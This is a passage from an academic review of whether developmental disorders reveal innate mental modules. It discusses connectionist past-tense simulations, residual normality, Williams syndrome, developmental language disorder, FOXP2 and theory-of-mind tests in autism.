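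Temple and the linguist Harald Clahsen, who had helped to report the original finding, replied that Thomas and his colleagues had averaged results over people of very different ages and abilities. They said that new cases confirmed the problem with exceptions and showed it in plurals and comparative adjectives too. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith answered that an effect strong enough to appear in four people should have been obvious in 21. They added that larger studies had failed to repeat five findings from the same four participants, and that even Clahsen and Temple's reanalysis found problems with both regular and irregular verbs. Some individuals may really differ in this way, but four people are too few to show that the condition as a whole spares one mechanism.

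The philosopher Philip Gerrans raised a further difficulty for the view that SLI damages a grammar module and Williams syndrome spares it. If the module is intact in Williams syndrome, it is hard to explain why language develops unusually, and if it is missing, the condition should resemble SLI. Most plausibly, the module is present but has developed abnormally, which means giving up the assumption of residual normality.

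### The same damage before and after learning

To find out how much development matters, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged identical neural networks either before training them on the past tense, to represent a developmental condition, or afterwards, to represent an adult injury. No one had previously made this comparison directly.

The networks learned the past tenses of 500 one-syllable verbs in an artificial language that resembled English in its main patterns. Of these verbs, 410 were regular, 20 stayed the same in the past tense (like "hit"), 68 changed a vowel (like "hide" and "hid") and 2 changed completely (like "go" and "went"). Each network had 90 input units for the sounds of the verb, 50 hidden units and 100 output units for the past tense. After going through the whole list 5,000 times, undamaged networks produced the correct past tense of every verb, and added the right ending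 to 77% of new verbs.

The researchers damaged the network by removing connections, adding random noise to the hidden units, or making units respond more sharply to small changes in their input.

| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Removing 80% reduced regular verbs to about 90% correct | Removing 2.5% had about the same effect |
| Adding noise (standard deviation, for units with activity between 0 and 1) | At 0.2, the network learned nothing | At 0.7, the network still got some verbs right |
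| Making units respond more sharply | Little effect | Exceptions fell from 100% to 30% correct, while regular verbs fell only slightly |

A network that loses connections early can still learn with those that remain, whereas a trained network loses knowledge it has already stored. Noise does more harm to an untrained network, which never gets a clear example to learn from, than to a trained one, which can tolerate it.

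Early and late damage had different effects even when the overall impairment looked similar. With noise that left regular verbs at about 90% correct, early-damaged networks got 69% of the vowel-changing exceptions right. Late-damaged networks got 79%, although they were slightly worse at regular verbs. A researcher who tested only whether exceptions were harder than regular verbs would have seen no difference between early and late damage.

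Susan Levine and two colleagues objected in a commentary that the networks had no chance to relearn after late damage, whereas people with brain injuries often recover some abilities. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith agreed that leaving out relearning was unrealistic. Retraining could well have narrowed the gap between early and late damage, so the figures should be taken as evidence that timing can matter, not as estimates of how much it matters in people.

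James McClelland and Gary Lupyan used the same type of network to challenge Pinker's inference more directly. They removed 80% of the connections from some networks before training. In others, they hid the regular ending 60% of the time to simulate a child who has trouble hearing the faint final sound in "liked" or "loved."

| Network | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100% | 100% |
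| Fewer connections | 75% | 22% |
| Trouble hearing the ending | 38% | 97% |

This is a clear double dissociation in a system with only one mechanism. Pinker's conclusion therefore needs more support than a pair of opposite impairments, because one mechanism with two different early problems could also produce them. McClelland and Lupyan did not present the system as a realistic model of any child, and it does not show that people learn regular and irregular verbs in the same way.

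### When residual normality holds

A network with one route can't show whether damage to one component leaves another normal, so Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith built a network with two routes for a second simulation. The direct route connected the input straight to the output and learned quickly, which suited it to regular verbs. The indirect route passed through 20 hidden units and learned more slowly, but could handle exceptions better. The verbs were the same as before, except that 10 now changed completely instead of 2.

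Neither route started with any information about verbs. During training, the direct route came to contribute more to regular verbs and the indirect route more to exceptions, though each still contributed to both.

The researchers then removed between 60% and 100% of the connections in one route before training. Whichever route they damaged, the other took over part of its work. This lowered performance, because a route that normally specialized in regular verbs now also had to learn more exceptions. When the indirect route lost 60% of its connections, the final score for regular verbs fell from 100% to 99%, and when it lost 90%, the score fell to 95%. Temple and Clahsen described this network's performance on regular verbs as intact. But a small decline is what one would expect if the direct route had changed to compensate, and a standard test could easily fail to detect it.

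Residual normality did hold in a comparison version of the network. The researchers trained the direct route only on regular verbs and the indirect route only on exceptions, and tested each separately. Damage to one route then had no effect on the other. But this arrangement needs a mechanism that sorts the verbs in advance and decides which route should answer, and the researchers assumed that it existed. A defender of residual normality would have to explain where this mechanism comes from, whether from the genes or from earlier learning.

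When the researchers damaged the indirect route, both versions had trouble with exceptions but did well on regular verbs. In the version with presorted verbs, good performance on regular verbs came from a normal direct route. In the other version, after early damage, this performance came from two routes that had both developed atypically. A psychologist who saw only the scores could not have known which network produced them.

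Besides sorting in advance, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith suggest four conditions that might produce residual normality, though they didn't simulate them:

- Each route is almost useless for the other's task. In one model of how infants reach for objects, a channel that tracks position contains little information about identity, so it could not easily replace a channel that recognizes objects.
- The routes compete so strongly that the winner alone learns a given type of item, and the same route wins despite the damage.
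- The routes specialize early and permanently, before the fault has any effect.
- Each route has too little capacity to take over the other's work. This would help, but would not be enough by itself.

The condition about capacity creates a difficulty for Pinker's account of SLI. A child whose rule mechanism fails could still memorize the past tense of regular verbs. Children with SLI don't do this well enough to hide the problem, which the account can explain only if memory can hold a couple of hundred exceptions but not a couple of thousand common regular verbs. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith point out that the account's supporters offered no evidence for such a limit.

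### Objections to the simulations

Richard Cooper, a psychologist who agreed that residual normality needs testing, thought the simulations provided only weak evidence against it. Both simulations used backpropagation, a method that changes connections throughout a network to reduce errors in its output. This method makes one part compensate for another, and most researchers doubt that brains learn in exactly this way. Levine and her colleagues showed mathematically that complete residual normality is impossible in a network of this type. Both routes contribute to the same output units, so damage to one changes the errors used to adjust the other.

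This is a strong objection to treating the second simulation as an experiment that could have had a different result. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith replied that backpropagation stands for a broader class of methods that learn from errors, and that, as far as they could tell, several other models of the past tense would not show residual normality either. They also said that their work did not disprove the assumption. The work is valuable because it shows how much a theory must add before one component can fail without affecting the others.

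Residual normality could hold for some children even if it fails in the networks. Franck Ramus, who studies dyslexia, offered the best evidence for this. He and his colleagues gave 16 adults with dyslexia and 16 without it about ten hours of tests. All 16 with dyslexia had trouble with phonology, the mental representation of speech sounds. Ten also had problems with hearing tasks, four with movement and two with vision. But five did normally on all the hearing, vision and movement tests, which Ramus considered a clear demonstration of residual normality. He linked the problem with phonology to small abnormalities that form before birth in language areas of the left hemisphere.

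Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith welcomed this as an attempt at a developmental explanation, but replied that adults with unusually good vision or motor skills might have compensated for early problems. That is possible, but if every normal score might be the result of compensation, no test of adults could support residual normality. The evidence from these five people should count in its favor until someone finds an abnormality that the tests missed.

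Ramus defended residual normality only for abilities outside phonology and reading. He agreed that the letter-to-sound and whole-word routes can't really develop independently, and so accepted the criticism of the usual account of phonological dyslexia in children. It is easier to believe that a child's vision develops normally despite a problem with speech sounds than that one way of reading does so despite a problem with the other.

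Naama Friedmann and Aviah Gvion described an even more specific problem, called letter position dyslexia, in which people read "beard" as "bread." Adults who acquired it after an injury put letters in the wrong order in 21% of cases and substituted a different letter in only 1%. For 12 young people who had always had it, the figures were 15% and 1%. In both groups, the errors almost always involved letters in the middle of a word.

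The young people also made errors that the adults did not, such as choosing the wrong pronunciation for Hebrew words whose spelling omits the vowels. Friedmann and Gvion attributed these errors to a lack of reading experience and denied that they counted against residual normality. But if a problem with letter order leads a child to learn fewer written words, that problem has affected the development of another part of the child's reading system. The case is good evidence that a developmental impairment can be very specific at its source, but it also shows how such an impairment can go on to affect other abilities.

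Following children from infancy would help distinguish an original problem from its later effects. The neuroscientist Paula Tallal reported that babies' ability to process rapid sounds at seven and a half months was the best single predictor of their language up to age two. This ability and being male together accounted for about 40% of the variation in language at three, but the ability did not predict which children would do poorly on nonverbal tests. This supports the idea that an early, general weakness in hearing can have a much more specific effect later.

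However, it may not explain reading problems. Josie Briscoe, another commentator, compared 19 children with impaired hearing, 14 with SLI and 20 with neither. On word reading, the children with impaired hearing averaged 107, close to the 111 of those with neither condition, while those with SLI averaged 76. Impaired hearing is therefore not enough to cause poor reading, even if certain problems with rapid sounds contribute to it.

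The psychologist Gary Marcus warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that the mind has no modules just because a condition affects many abilities. A chicken's wing and leg are separate limbs, but largely the same genes direct their growth. Likewise, a language system might have specialized parts and still use a form of memory that other abilities share, so a fault in that memory would impair both language and those other abilities.

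## Williams syndrome and developmental language disorder

Pinker's "genetic double dissociation" concerned more than verbs. In *Can Developmental Disorders Reveal the Component Parts of the Human Language Faculty?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2005) quote his claim that the genes of people with Williams syndrome impair their intelligence but spare their grammar, while the genes of children with specific language impairment do the opposite. If he is right, grammar depends on a system that can develop normally when much of the mind does not. Other psychologists made a similar claim about face recognition in Williams syndrome.

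### An uneven set of abilities

People with Williams syndrome lack 26 to 28 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. Nearly identical stretches of DNA lie on either side of these genes. When an egg or sperm cell forms, the stretches sometimes line up wrongly and the genes between them are lost, so the condition usually arises by chance in families with no history of it. According to *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, it occurs in about 1 in 7,500 births, though some estimates are as low as 1 in 20,000. One of the missing genes produces elastin, which lets arteries stretch, and many people with the condition have narrowed arteries. People with Williams syndrome also tend to be very friendly with strangers and anxious about new situations.

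People with Williams syndrome have an average IQ between 50 and 60, but some of their abilities are much stronger than others. Karmiloff-Smith, Thomas and colleagues (2004), in *Exploring the Williams syndrome face-processing debate*, tested 12 people with the condition whose average age was 30. Their vocabulary was typical of a child of nearly 14, but they performed like five-year-olds on a test of constructing patterns.

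The psychologist Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues drew attention to this contrast in the late 1980s. They reported that adolescents and adults with Williams syndrome spoke fluently and scored normally on tests of face recognition, although they had great difficulty with spatial tasks and problem solving. The argument for innate modules then runs:

1. People with Williams syndrome have low general intelligence.
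2. They nevertheless use grammar and recognize faces normally.
3. Grammar and face recognition therefore do not depend on general intelligence.
4. The condition is genetic, so it affects the brain from the start of development.
5. The systems for grammar and faces must therefore be innately separate from the rest of the mind, and the missing genes do not affect them.

The last step assumes residual normality, and the second step depends on what the tests measure. In *What can developmental disorders tell us about the neurocomputational constraints*, Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas point out that researchers who call an ability "intact" are claiming both that people's scores fall within the normal range and that the mental processes behind those scores developed normally. The scores alone cannot establish the claim about mental processes.

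Pinker also suggested that one missing gene, *LIMK1*, helps to build the brain networks for spatial reasoning, and that the other missing genes are not needed for language or face perception. However, Karmiloff-Smith describes three people who lacked one copy of both *LIMK1* and the elastin gene but had neither intellectual disability nor the usual spatial problems. Although there are only three cases, they show that losing one copy of *LIMK1* is not enough to cause these problems.

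### Recognizing faces

Much of the early evidence about faces came from the Benton Facial Recognition Test, in which people look at a photograph of a stranger and find the same person among several other photographs. They can do this by featural processing, which compares single features such as noses, or by configural processing, which takes account of the distances between features. Two faces with identical eyes and mouths can still look different if the eyes are closer together in one. A third method, holistic processing, combines the features into a single whole without necessarily registering the exact distances.

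Turning a face upside down makes configural processing especially difficult. Most people are therefore much worse at recognizing inverted faces, and the size of this inversion effect roughly indicates how much they normally rely on the spacing between features. In 1999, Christine Deruelle and her colleagues compared 12 people with Williams syndrome, aged 7 to 23, with typical people of the same age or mental age. Inversion made less difference to those with Williams syndrome, which suggests that they relied more on individual features even when the faces were upright.

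Two studies from 2003 seemed to contradict this. Deruelle's group found that 12 children and adolescents with Williams syndrome, like typical children, matched blurred faces more easily than faces that showed only fine detail. Helen Tager-Flusberg and her colleagues tested 47 people with Williams syndrome and 39 typical people of the same age. Both groups recognized a feature more easily within a whole face than by itself, and the whole face helped them equally.

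Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reply that these studies tested holistic processing, which nobody had claimed was impaired. Tager-Flusberg's group did include inverted faces, but the participants with Williams syndrome did so badly on them that their inversion effect was impossible to interpret.

Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first, the adults with Williams syndrome were about as accurate overall as the comparison group at telling photographs of faces apart, but they were worse at noticing changes in spacing when the faces were upright, and inversion affected them less. In the second, which presented faces in a storybook, typical participants showed a clear inversion effect, while those with Williams syndrome showed only a weak one. The third used drawings of faces and other patterns. People with Williams syndrome had more trouble with spacing than would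 be expected from either their age or their Benton scores. The comparison with Benton scores is the most direct evidence that they reach those scores in a different way.

Deruelle's group had also found the spacing problem with geometric shapes in 1999, so it may be part of the wider spatial difficulty in Williams syndrome. A defender of modules could say that the face system is normal but receives poor spatial information. Even so, a spatial weakness would have affected face processing, which was supposed to have developed independently of spatial ability.

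### Faces in early childhood

If people with Williams syndrome were born with a normal face module, their unusual way of recognizing faces might develop only later. D'Souza, Cole and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of it in very young children in *Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy*. They tested 92 children and excluded 24 who were fussy or drowsy. The remaining 68 were 21 children with Williams syndrome, 11 with Down syndrome and 36 typical children. All three groups had average mental ages of 14 to 16 months, but their actual ages averaged 26, 31 and 14 months respectively.

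The children repeatedly saw a simple yellow face with round eyes. They then saw it beside a new face. Some new faces had square or diamond-shaped eyes, and others had the original features moved closer together or farther apart. Young children often look longer at something new, so a longer look at the new face suggests they noticed the change.

The proportion of time children spent looking at the new face, which was the main measure, did not differ significantly between the groups or between the two kinds of change. The researchers then subtracted each child's longest look at the familiar face from the longest look at the new one, a measure they considered more sensitive. In the first four tests, typical children looked significantly longer at the face with altered spacing, and children with Williams syndrome looked longer at the face with altered eyes, though this second result was only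 just significant (*p* = 0.050). Children with Down syndrome showed no significant preference, so a low IQ by itself does not explain the pattern in Williams syndrome.

D'Souza and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that children with Williams syndrome notice facial features but not spacing. In a direct comparison, these children differed significantly from typical children in their response to altered eyes, but not in their response to altered spacing. Typical children also tended to look longer at the familiar face when the eyes had changed, so they may have noticed the change and preferred the face they knew. The children with Williams syndrome were about two years old and had already spent a long time looking at faces, so the experiment cannot show how their face recognition began.

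Evidence from the brain also suggests an unusual course of development. Karmiloff-Smith reports that in people with Williams syndrome, both faces and language evoke patterns of electrical brain activity that do not appear at any age in typical development. Their fusiform face area is larger than usual, which could be a cause of their interest in faces or a result of the time they spend looking at them.

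### Developmental prosopagnosia

Developmental prosopagnosia is a lifelong difficulty in recognizing faces without any known brain injury. People with the condition may fail to recognize close relatives by their faces, and often rely on hair, clothes, voice or gait instead. Most have normal intelligence and eyesight. On the early view of Williams syndrome, the two conditions would form a double dissociation, with face recognition impaired in one and general intelligence in the other.

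Developmental prosopagnosia provides better evidence for a specialized face system, because the problem can be quite selective. In 2005, Brad Duchaine and Ken Nakayama tested seven people with the condition on faces and on several kinds of object, and found clear differences between the two. But such selective cases may not be typical. Geskin and Behrmann reviewed published cases in 2018 and found that about 80% of the people for whom there was enough evidence also had some trouble with objects.

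Some people with developmental prosopagnosia cannot recognize their own relatives but still score normally on the Benton test, because they can match the photographs by comparing features. A normal score is therefore poor evidence that face recognition is intact in people with Williams syndrome.

Even a very selective problem with faces wouldn't show that the face system is innate, since a child might be born with a less specialized visual system that never becomes good at faces.

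### Language in Williams syndrome

Children with Williams syndrome start to talk late. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith report that infants with the condition are 10 to 20 months behind typical infants in picking out words from speech. They also have trouble understanding pointing, which normally helps children work out what a new word refers to. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* adds that many of them name objects several months before they start pointing to share their interest. They therefore seem to learn words in an unusual way as well as more slowly.

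People with Williams syndrome have uneven grammar even as adults. Carolyn Mervis and her colleagues studied 77 people with the syndrome, aged 5 to 52. Only 22% of the adults passed the relative-clause part of a grammar test, which had sentences such as "the boy who has the hat is running." Only 9% passed the part on harder embedded sentences, such as "the cup the spoon is in is blue." French speakers with the syndrome more often fail to make adjectives agree with nouns in gender. However, Mervis's group also found that children with Williams syndrome used grammar as complex as expected for the length of their sentences, which was not true of children with Down syndrome, autism or fragile X syndrome. Some of these results could come from slow but otherwise ordinary development, since typical young children also struggle with embedded sentences.

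The largest summary is *A systematic review and meta-analysis of morphosyntactic skills in Williams syndrome* (Almería-Morena and Romero-Rivas, 2026), which combines 38 studies with 1,878 participants. People with Williams syndrome had worse grammar than typical people of the same age or the same mental age, but better grammar than people with other disabilities. The only tasks on which they did not differ significantly from comparison groups involved repeating what they heard.

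People with Williams syndrome may speak fluently because a good memory for sounds compensates for weaker grammar, which would fit the results for repetition. However, *Acoustic and phonological processes in Williams Syndrome* (2025), a review of 51 papers, found evidence of hearing loss and of difficulty in telling sounds apart.

Some psychologists had also claimed that Williams syndrome spares music, and that music and language are separate modules. Martínez-Castilla and Sotillo (2014), in *Pitch Processing in Children with Williams Syndrome*, asked 14 children with the condition to compare musical notes and to compare the rise and fall of spoken words. Children who did better with notes also did better with speech, and differences in age, vocabulary or memory for sounds did not explain this. The two abilities probably share a way of processing pitch. This would rule out complete separation,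 but grammar and melody could still have separate modules that both receive information about pitch.

### Low IQ and mental age

Karmiloff-Smith objects that IQ makes the language of people with Williams syndrome seem more surprising than it is. IQ compares a person with others of the same age, while mental age is the age at which a typical child gets the same result on a test. Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas give the example of a 25-year-old with an IQ of 53 who understands complicated sentences. This person may have a verbal mental age of 8, and typical eight-year-olds understand complicated sentences too, so the example is weaker evidence that grammar is independent of intelligence than the IQ score makes it seem.

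A verbal mental age is partly a measure of language, however, so it can't show that a person's other abilities are sufficient for their language. Nonverbal mental age is more relevant. Karmiloff-Smith says that it is usually well over 5 in people with Williams syndrome who speak fairly fluently, and that typical children have acquired most of their language by that age. The language of these people with Williams syndrome could therefore depend on general abilities at the level of a young child.

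This removes the apparent paradox but does not settle whether grammar depends on general intelligence. People with Down syndrome often have poorer language than people with Williams syndrome who have similar IQs, so something other than general ability must affect how well a person learns to speak. It could be a language module, but also hearing, memory for sounds or interest in other people. Dąbrowska therefore treats separations between language and general intelligence as minor support for Universal Grammar. Even a complete separation would suggest only that something about language is innate, without identifying a particular principle of grammar.

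### "Some," "or" and "not all"

The most recent evidence for a modular view concerns logical words. In *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*, Achimova, Musolino and colleagues (2026) tested 32 people with Williams syndrome, aged 11 to 47, and 32 typical adults. Some earlier researchers had suggested that people with Williams syndrome speak fluently but grasp meaning only shallowly. Words such as "some" are a good test of this idea because they describe relations between sets rather than things a child can see. "Some clouds are gray" is true if the set of clouds and the set of gray things share at least one member.

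In the first experiment, participants saw three white clouds and heard a prediction, such as "I bet that some of the clouds will turn gray." They then saw the outcome and said whether the speaker was right. When there was a definite correct answer, people with Williams syndrome gave it 93% of the time and typical adults 99%. The groups differed significantly only on "not all," which people with Williams syndrome still judged correctly more than 80% of the time.

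Other trials had no single correct answer. If all three clouds turn gray, "some of the clouds will turn gray" is logically true, because "some" does not exclude "all." But people who say "some" usually mean "some but not all," so a listener may reasonably reject the statement. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each group accepted the logical meaning.

| Word and outcome | Williams syndrome | Typical adults |
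|---|---|---|
| "Some," when all the objects changed | 70% | 65% |
| "Or," when both objects appeared | 87% | 64% |
| "Two," when three objects changed | 29% | 34% |
| "Not all," when no objects changed | 64% | 76% |

The groups did not differ significantly, although with four trials per word the study could have missed moderate differences. In a second experiment, participants chose the better of two descriptions, such as "some of the trees are green" and "all of the trees are green." People with Williams syndrome chose correctly 96% of the time. They therefore knew that "all" is the better word when it applies, and had not accepted "some" just because they couldn't think of an alternative.

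Achimova and colleagues argue that a good memory for phrases cannot explain these results. People rarely say "some" when they know "all" is true, so a learner who only memorized how others use the word would be unlikely to learn its logical meaning. The researchers conclude that people with Williams syndrome use the same principles of meaning as everyone else, and that these principles can develop despite severe problems with space and number. They see this as support for modularity, because one of Fodor's marks of a module is that it can be spared when other systems are impaired.

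The results are strong evidence against the idea that people with Williams syndrome understand language only superficially, but less clear evidence for a language module. Understanding that whatever is true of all clouds is true of some clouds is useful in reasoning as well as in language, so it might belong to a more general system. The study also had no comparison group with a similar mental age or a different disability. Achimova and colleagues say that typical children generally acquire these meanings before the age of 7. Karmiloff-Smith's point about mental age therefore applies here too.

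Achimova and colleagues also reject part of the original argument for modules. They think that in Williams syndrome, language, spatial ability and number all follow the typical path of development more slowly, and may stop developing in adolescence. People with the syndrome would then master abilities that typical children acquire early, but might never fully develop later ones, such as telling an ironic joke from a lie. If so, the contrast between good language and poor spatial ability comes partly from comparing early achievements with late ones. This account explains the results for logical words well, but has more difficulty explaining signs of an unusual path, such as naming objects before pointing at them.

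### Developmental language disorder

Specific language impairment is now usually called developmental language disorder. A panel of experts led by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recommended the change in 2017. The diagnosis covers children with lasting language problems that affect everyday life and do not come from a known condition such as hearing loss or autism. About 7% of children have it. The panel also dropped the requirement that a child's nonverbal ability be normal, since children with and without a large gap between verbal and nonverbal ability had similar language problems. The impairment had therefore looked specific to language partly because researchers had selected children with normal nonverbal intelligence.

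The linguist Heather van der Lely argued that at least some of these children are impaired only in grammar. She identified a subgroup who had trouble with relations between separate parts of a sentence. In "Anna says that Grandma is washing herself," for instance, "herself" must refer to Grandma. A child who doesn't grasp this rule can often guess the meaning from the situation, but will make mistakes when only the grammar gives the answer. Van der Lely thought these children lacked part of an innate, genetically controlled system for grammar.

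The main rival account starts with hearing. In Karmiloff-Smith's version, it has the following steps:

1. An infant's ability to process rapid changes in sound matures slightly late.
2. The infant therefore misses some brief sounds in speech. In English these include many grammatical endings, such as the "-ed" in "walked."
3. Without clear examples of these endings, the child learns grammar poorly.
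4. The child's hearing may later catch up, but by then the grammar has developed abnormally.

Tallal found that infants' processing of rapid sounds predicts their later language, which fits this account well. Early studies also reported that training children to hear rapid sounds improved their grammar.

Later evidence has been less favorable. In a trial reported in 2008, Ronald Gillam and colleagues randomly assigned 216 children with language impairment to one of four programs. Children who used software designed to train them to hear rapid sounds improved no more than children who played general educational computer games. In addition, many children with language problems do well on hearing tests. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith reply that a hearing problem in infancy might later become undetectable, in which case only studies that follow children from infancy can test the theory properly.

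Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also discuss a proposal by Michael Ullman and Elizabeth Pierpont that the disorder affects procedural memory, the system people use to gradually learn skills and sequences. Children would then have trouble learning grammatical rules, and might compensate by memorizing whole phrases. A problem with procedural memory would also explain why many of them are clumsy. A 2014 analysis by Jarrad Lum and colleagues found that children with the disorder were, on average, somewhat worse at learning a sequence of button presses, but such tests give unreliable results for individual children. In 2024, Ullman and colleagues reviewed studies of brain anatomy and found the most consistent differences in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help people control movement and learn skills.

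None of these accounts explains every case. The evidence now favors several causes, with many genes each having a small effect, and affected children often have milder problems outside language. A small group of children could still have a problem limited to grammar. But such a problem at age ten would not show that a grammar module was faulty from birth, because a broader problem in infancy could have faded.

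### The KE family and *FOXP2*

Studies of a British family known as KE once seemed to show a direct link between a gene and grammar. About half of the family's members over three generations had severe problems with speech and language. In 1990, the linguist Myrna Gopnik suggested that the affected members could not represent grammatical features such as tense and number. In 2001, geneticists found that the affected members, but not the unaffected ones, had a mutation in one copy of the gene *FOXP2*. Newspapers described *FOXP2* as a gene for language, and Pinker welcomed the discovery as the dawn of "cognitive genetics."

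The affected members' problems were much broader than grammar. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith note that affected members had trouble controlling movements of the mouth and face, and with perceiving rhythms and tapping them out by hand. Brain scans showed differences well outside the usual language areas. Affected members' nonverbal IQ averaged 86, compared with 104 for unaffected relatives, although some affected members scored above 100.

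*FOXP2* also affects more than language. Its protein controls the activity of other genes in several organs, including the brain and the lungs. Other animals have versions of the gene, and young zebra finches copy their tutors' songs less accurately when researchers reduce its activity in part of the brain. Most children with developmental language disorder have no mutation in *FOXP2*.

The KE family therefore provides no evidence of a gene that builds a grammar module and nothing else. It does not rule out a grammar module, because separate systems can share genes, as a chicken's wings and legs do. But it makes the "genetic double dissociation" much harder to defend, because the genes involved do not impair only grammar.

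### Equal scores and different processes

Two people can get the same score on the Benton test in different ways, one by judging the spacing of the features and the other by comparing noses, so equal scores do not show that they have the same face system. If people with Williams syndrome resemble the second person, they do not have a normal face module spared by the missing genes, and they are no longer evidence that such a module is innate. The evidence that they resemble the second person is good in adults and weaker in young children.

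D'Souza and colleagues conclude that theorists can no longer use Williams syndrome to argue for an innate face module. Typical people may still have such a module, however. A nativist could hold that everyone inherits one, and that Williams syndrome damages it or deprives it of good spatial information. Selective cases of developmental prosopagnosia also still need an explanation.

The fact that people with Williams syndrome process faces differently does not show that they lack a face module of their own. Karmiloff-Smith accepts that they may have one, which would have formed gradually, like the typical one, but along an unusual path. A system that compares facial features could be as fast, automatic and encapsulated as one that judges the spacing between them. To find out whether it is encapsulated, researchers would have to test whether a person's beliefs affect how it works, for example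 by telling participants that two photographs show the same man and measuring whether the faces then look more alike to them.

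## Autism and the theory-of-mind module

Evidence from autism has been central to the debate over whether people have a module for theory of mind. Autism is a lifelong condition that clinicians diagnose from behavior. The current American criteria require persistent difficulties with social communication and relationships, plus at least two of four other features: repetitive movements or speech, a need for sameness, unusually strong interests, and unusual reactions to sensations. Some autistic people find social situations very hard but excel at subjects such as mathematics. In the 1980s, psychologists in London proposed that the social difficulties come from an impairment in one component of the mind, which represents what people think.

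### A mechanism for representing thoughts

Someone who sees a person running toward a departing train assumes that the runner believes the train is leaving and wants to get on it. Scholl and Leslie (1999) use this example to introduce the idea that theory of mind comes from an innate, encapsulated and domain-specific part of the mind.

Alan Leslie developed the idea of a theory-of-mind module from pretend play. A two-year-old who watches her mother pretend that a banana is a telephone doesn't come to believe that bananas are telephones. Leslie reasoned that the child must represent "the banana is a telephone" as something her mother is pretending, separate from her own beliefs about bananas. She would need the same form of representation for someone's false belief. Psychologists call this metarepresentation, the representing of a representation as a representation. Autistic children tend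 to pretend less than other children, and Leslie suggested that the mechanism for metarepresentation develops atypically in them.

Simon Baron-Cohen added simpler mechanisms that supply the theory-of-mind mechanism with information. One detects where a pair of eyes is looking, and another detects when the child and someone else are attending to the same thing. He thought that most autistic children can follow a gaze but have trouble with shared attention, and that their theory-of-mind mechanism therefore receives too little input.

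Neither psychologist thought that everything people know about minds is innate. When a critic called Leslie's account nondevelopmental, Leslie and Frith replied that it describes only part of the basis from which a child's theory of mind develops.

### False beliefs and false photographs

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, tested the idea with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief should choose the basket.

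| Group | Number of children | Average verbal mental age | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 5 years 5 months | 20% |
| Down syndrome | 14 | 2 years 11 months | 86% |
| Typical | 27 | 4 years 5 months (actual age) | 85% |

Every child could say which doll was which, where the marble had been at first and where it was now. The autistic children who gave the wrong answer had therefore followed the story, but they expected Sally to look where the marble really was. Low general ability doesn't explain this, because the children with Down syndrome had lower mental ages and did much better.

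The result could still reflect a general problem with representations that no longer match the world. Deborah Zaitchik designed a test that helps check this. A child takes an instant photograph of a toy, someone moves the toy, and the child must say where the toy is in the photograph. As in the test with Sally, the child must ignore the toy's present position and report an outdated one. In the early 1990s, two research teams found that autistic children usually answered the photograph question correctly but the belief question incorrectly. Typical young children do not find the photograph question easier than the belief question.

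In *Studies of Theory of Mind*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues later compared reasoning about minds with reasoning about physical objects in children with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people without a delay in language. The children did well on the physical problems but poorly on a test of reading expressions.

In the fMRI experiments described earlier, some brain areas responded to stories about people's thoughts but not to stories about physical representations. Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), in *Functional Neuroimaging of Theory of Mind*, compare responses to false beliefs and false photographs in 63 people and show such areas on both sides of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. However, *Similar brain activation during false belief tasks* (2013) reports that these areas respond in much the same way in autistic and typical adults. The scans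 are therefore good evidence for some specialization in typical adults, but they don't show that autistic people lack it.

### From the tests to a module

The argument for a module combines these findings:

1. Autistic children fail false-belief tests more often than other children of similar or lower mental age.
2. They pass false-photograph tests, which make similar demands on memory and reasoning.
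3. Their difficulty therefore concerns mental states, not intelligence or representations in general.
4. The best explanation is that people have a mechanism dedicated to representing mental states, and that it develops atypically in autism.
5. Autism begins early and has a genetic basis, so the mechanism is probably innate.

The argument assumes residual normality, meaning that the autistic child's other abilities developed normally. It also has no premise about encapsulation, so at best it supports an innate, domain-specific mechanism, which is a module in a weaker sense than Fodor's.

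### Autistic people who pass

Four of the 20 autistic children in the original study passed the test, and later results vary widely. LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, cites studies in which 85%, 45% and 10% of autistic participants failed. If a missing mechanism caused autism, nearly every autistic person should fail it.

One explanation for why some autistic people pass false-belief tests is that their theory-of-mind mechanism develops late. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that typical children had an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about 4, whereas autistic children did not until about 9. Another explanation is that some autistic people work out the answer through slower, more deliberate reasoning. Researchers therefore devised harder tests, such as asking what one character thinks another believes, and many autistic people who pass the simpler test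 fail these.

In 2009, Atsushi Senju and colleagues tracked the eyes of adults with Asperger syndrome who could pass spoken false-belief tests. During a silent film, typical adults looked ahead to the place where an actor with a false belief would search, but the autistic adults did not. This seemed to be strong evidence that the autistic adults passed the spoken tests by deliberate reasoning instead of by a fast, automatic mechanism. However, other laboratories have since had trouble reproducing the anticipatory looking even in typical adults, so the study is weak evidence for this explanation.

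Compensation is a reasonable explanation in particular cases, but it could explain away any normal score, as in the dispute over adults with dyslexia. Defenders need a way to detect compensation independently of the diagnosis.

### Language and executive function

False-belief tests also require language. LaCroix notes that children with language impairments but no social disability fail them too, and that general language ability predicts how well children do. Some versions use questions such as "What does Sally think is in the box?", which place one clause inside another. Deaf children whose parents do not sign also often pass late, although deafness is not thought to damage a theory-of-mind module.

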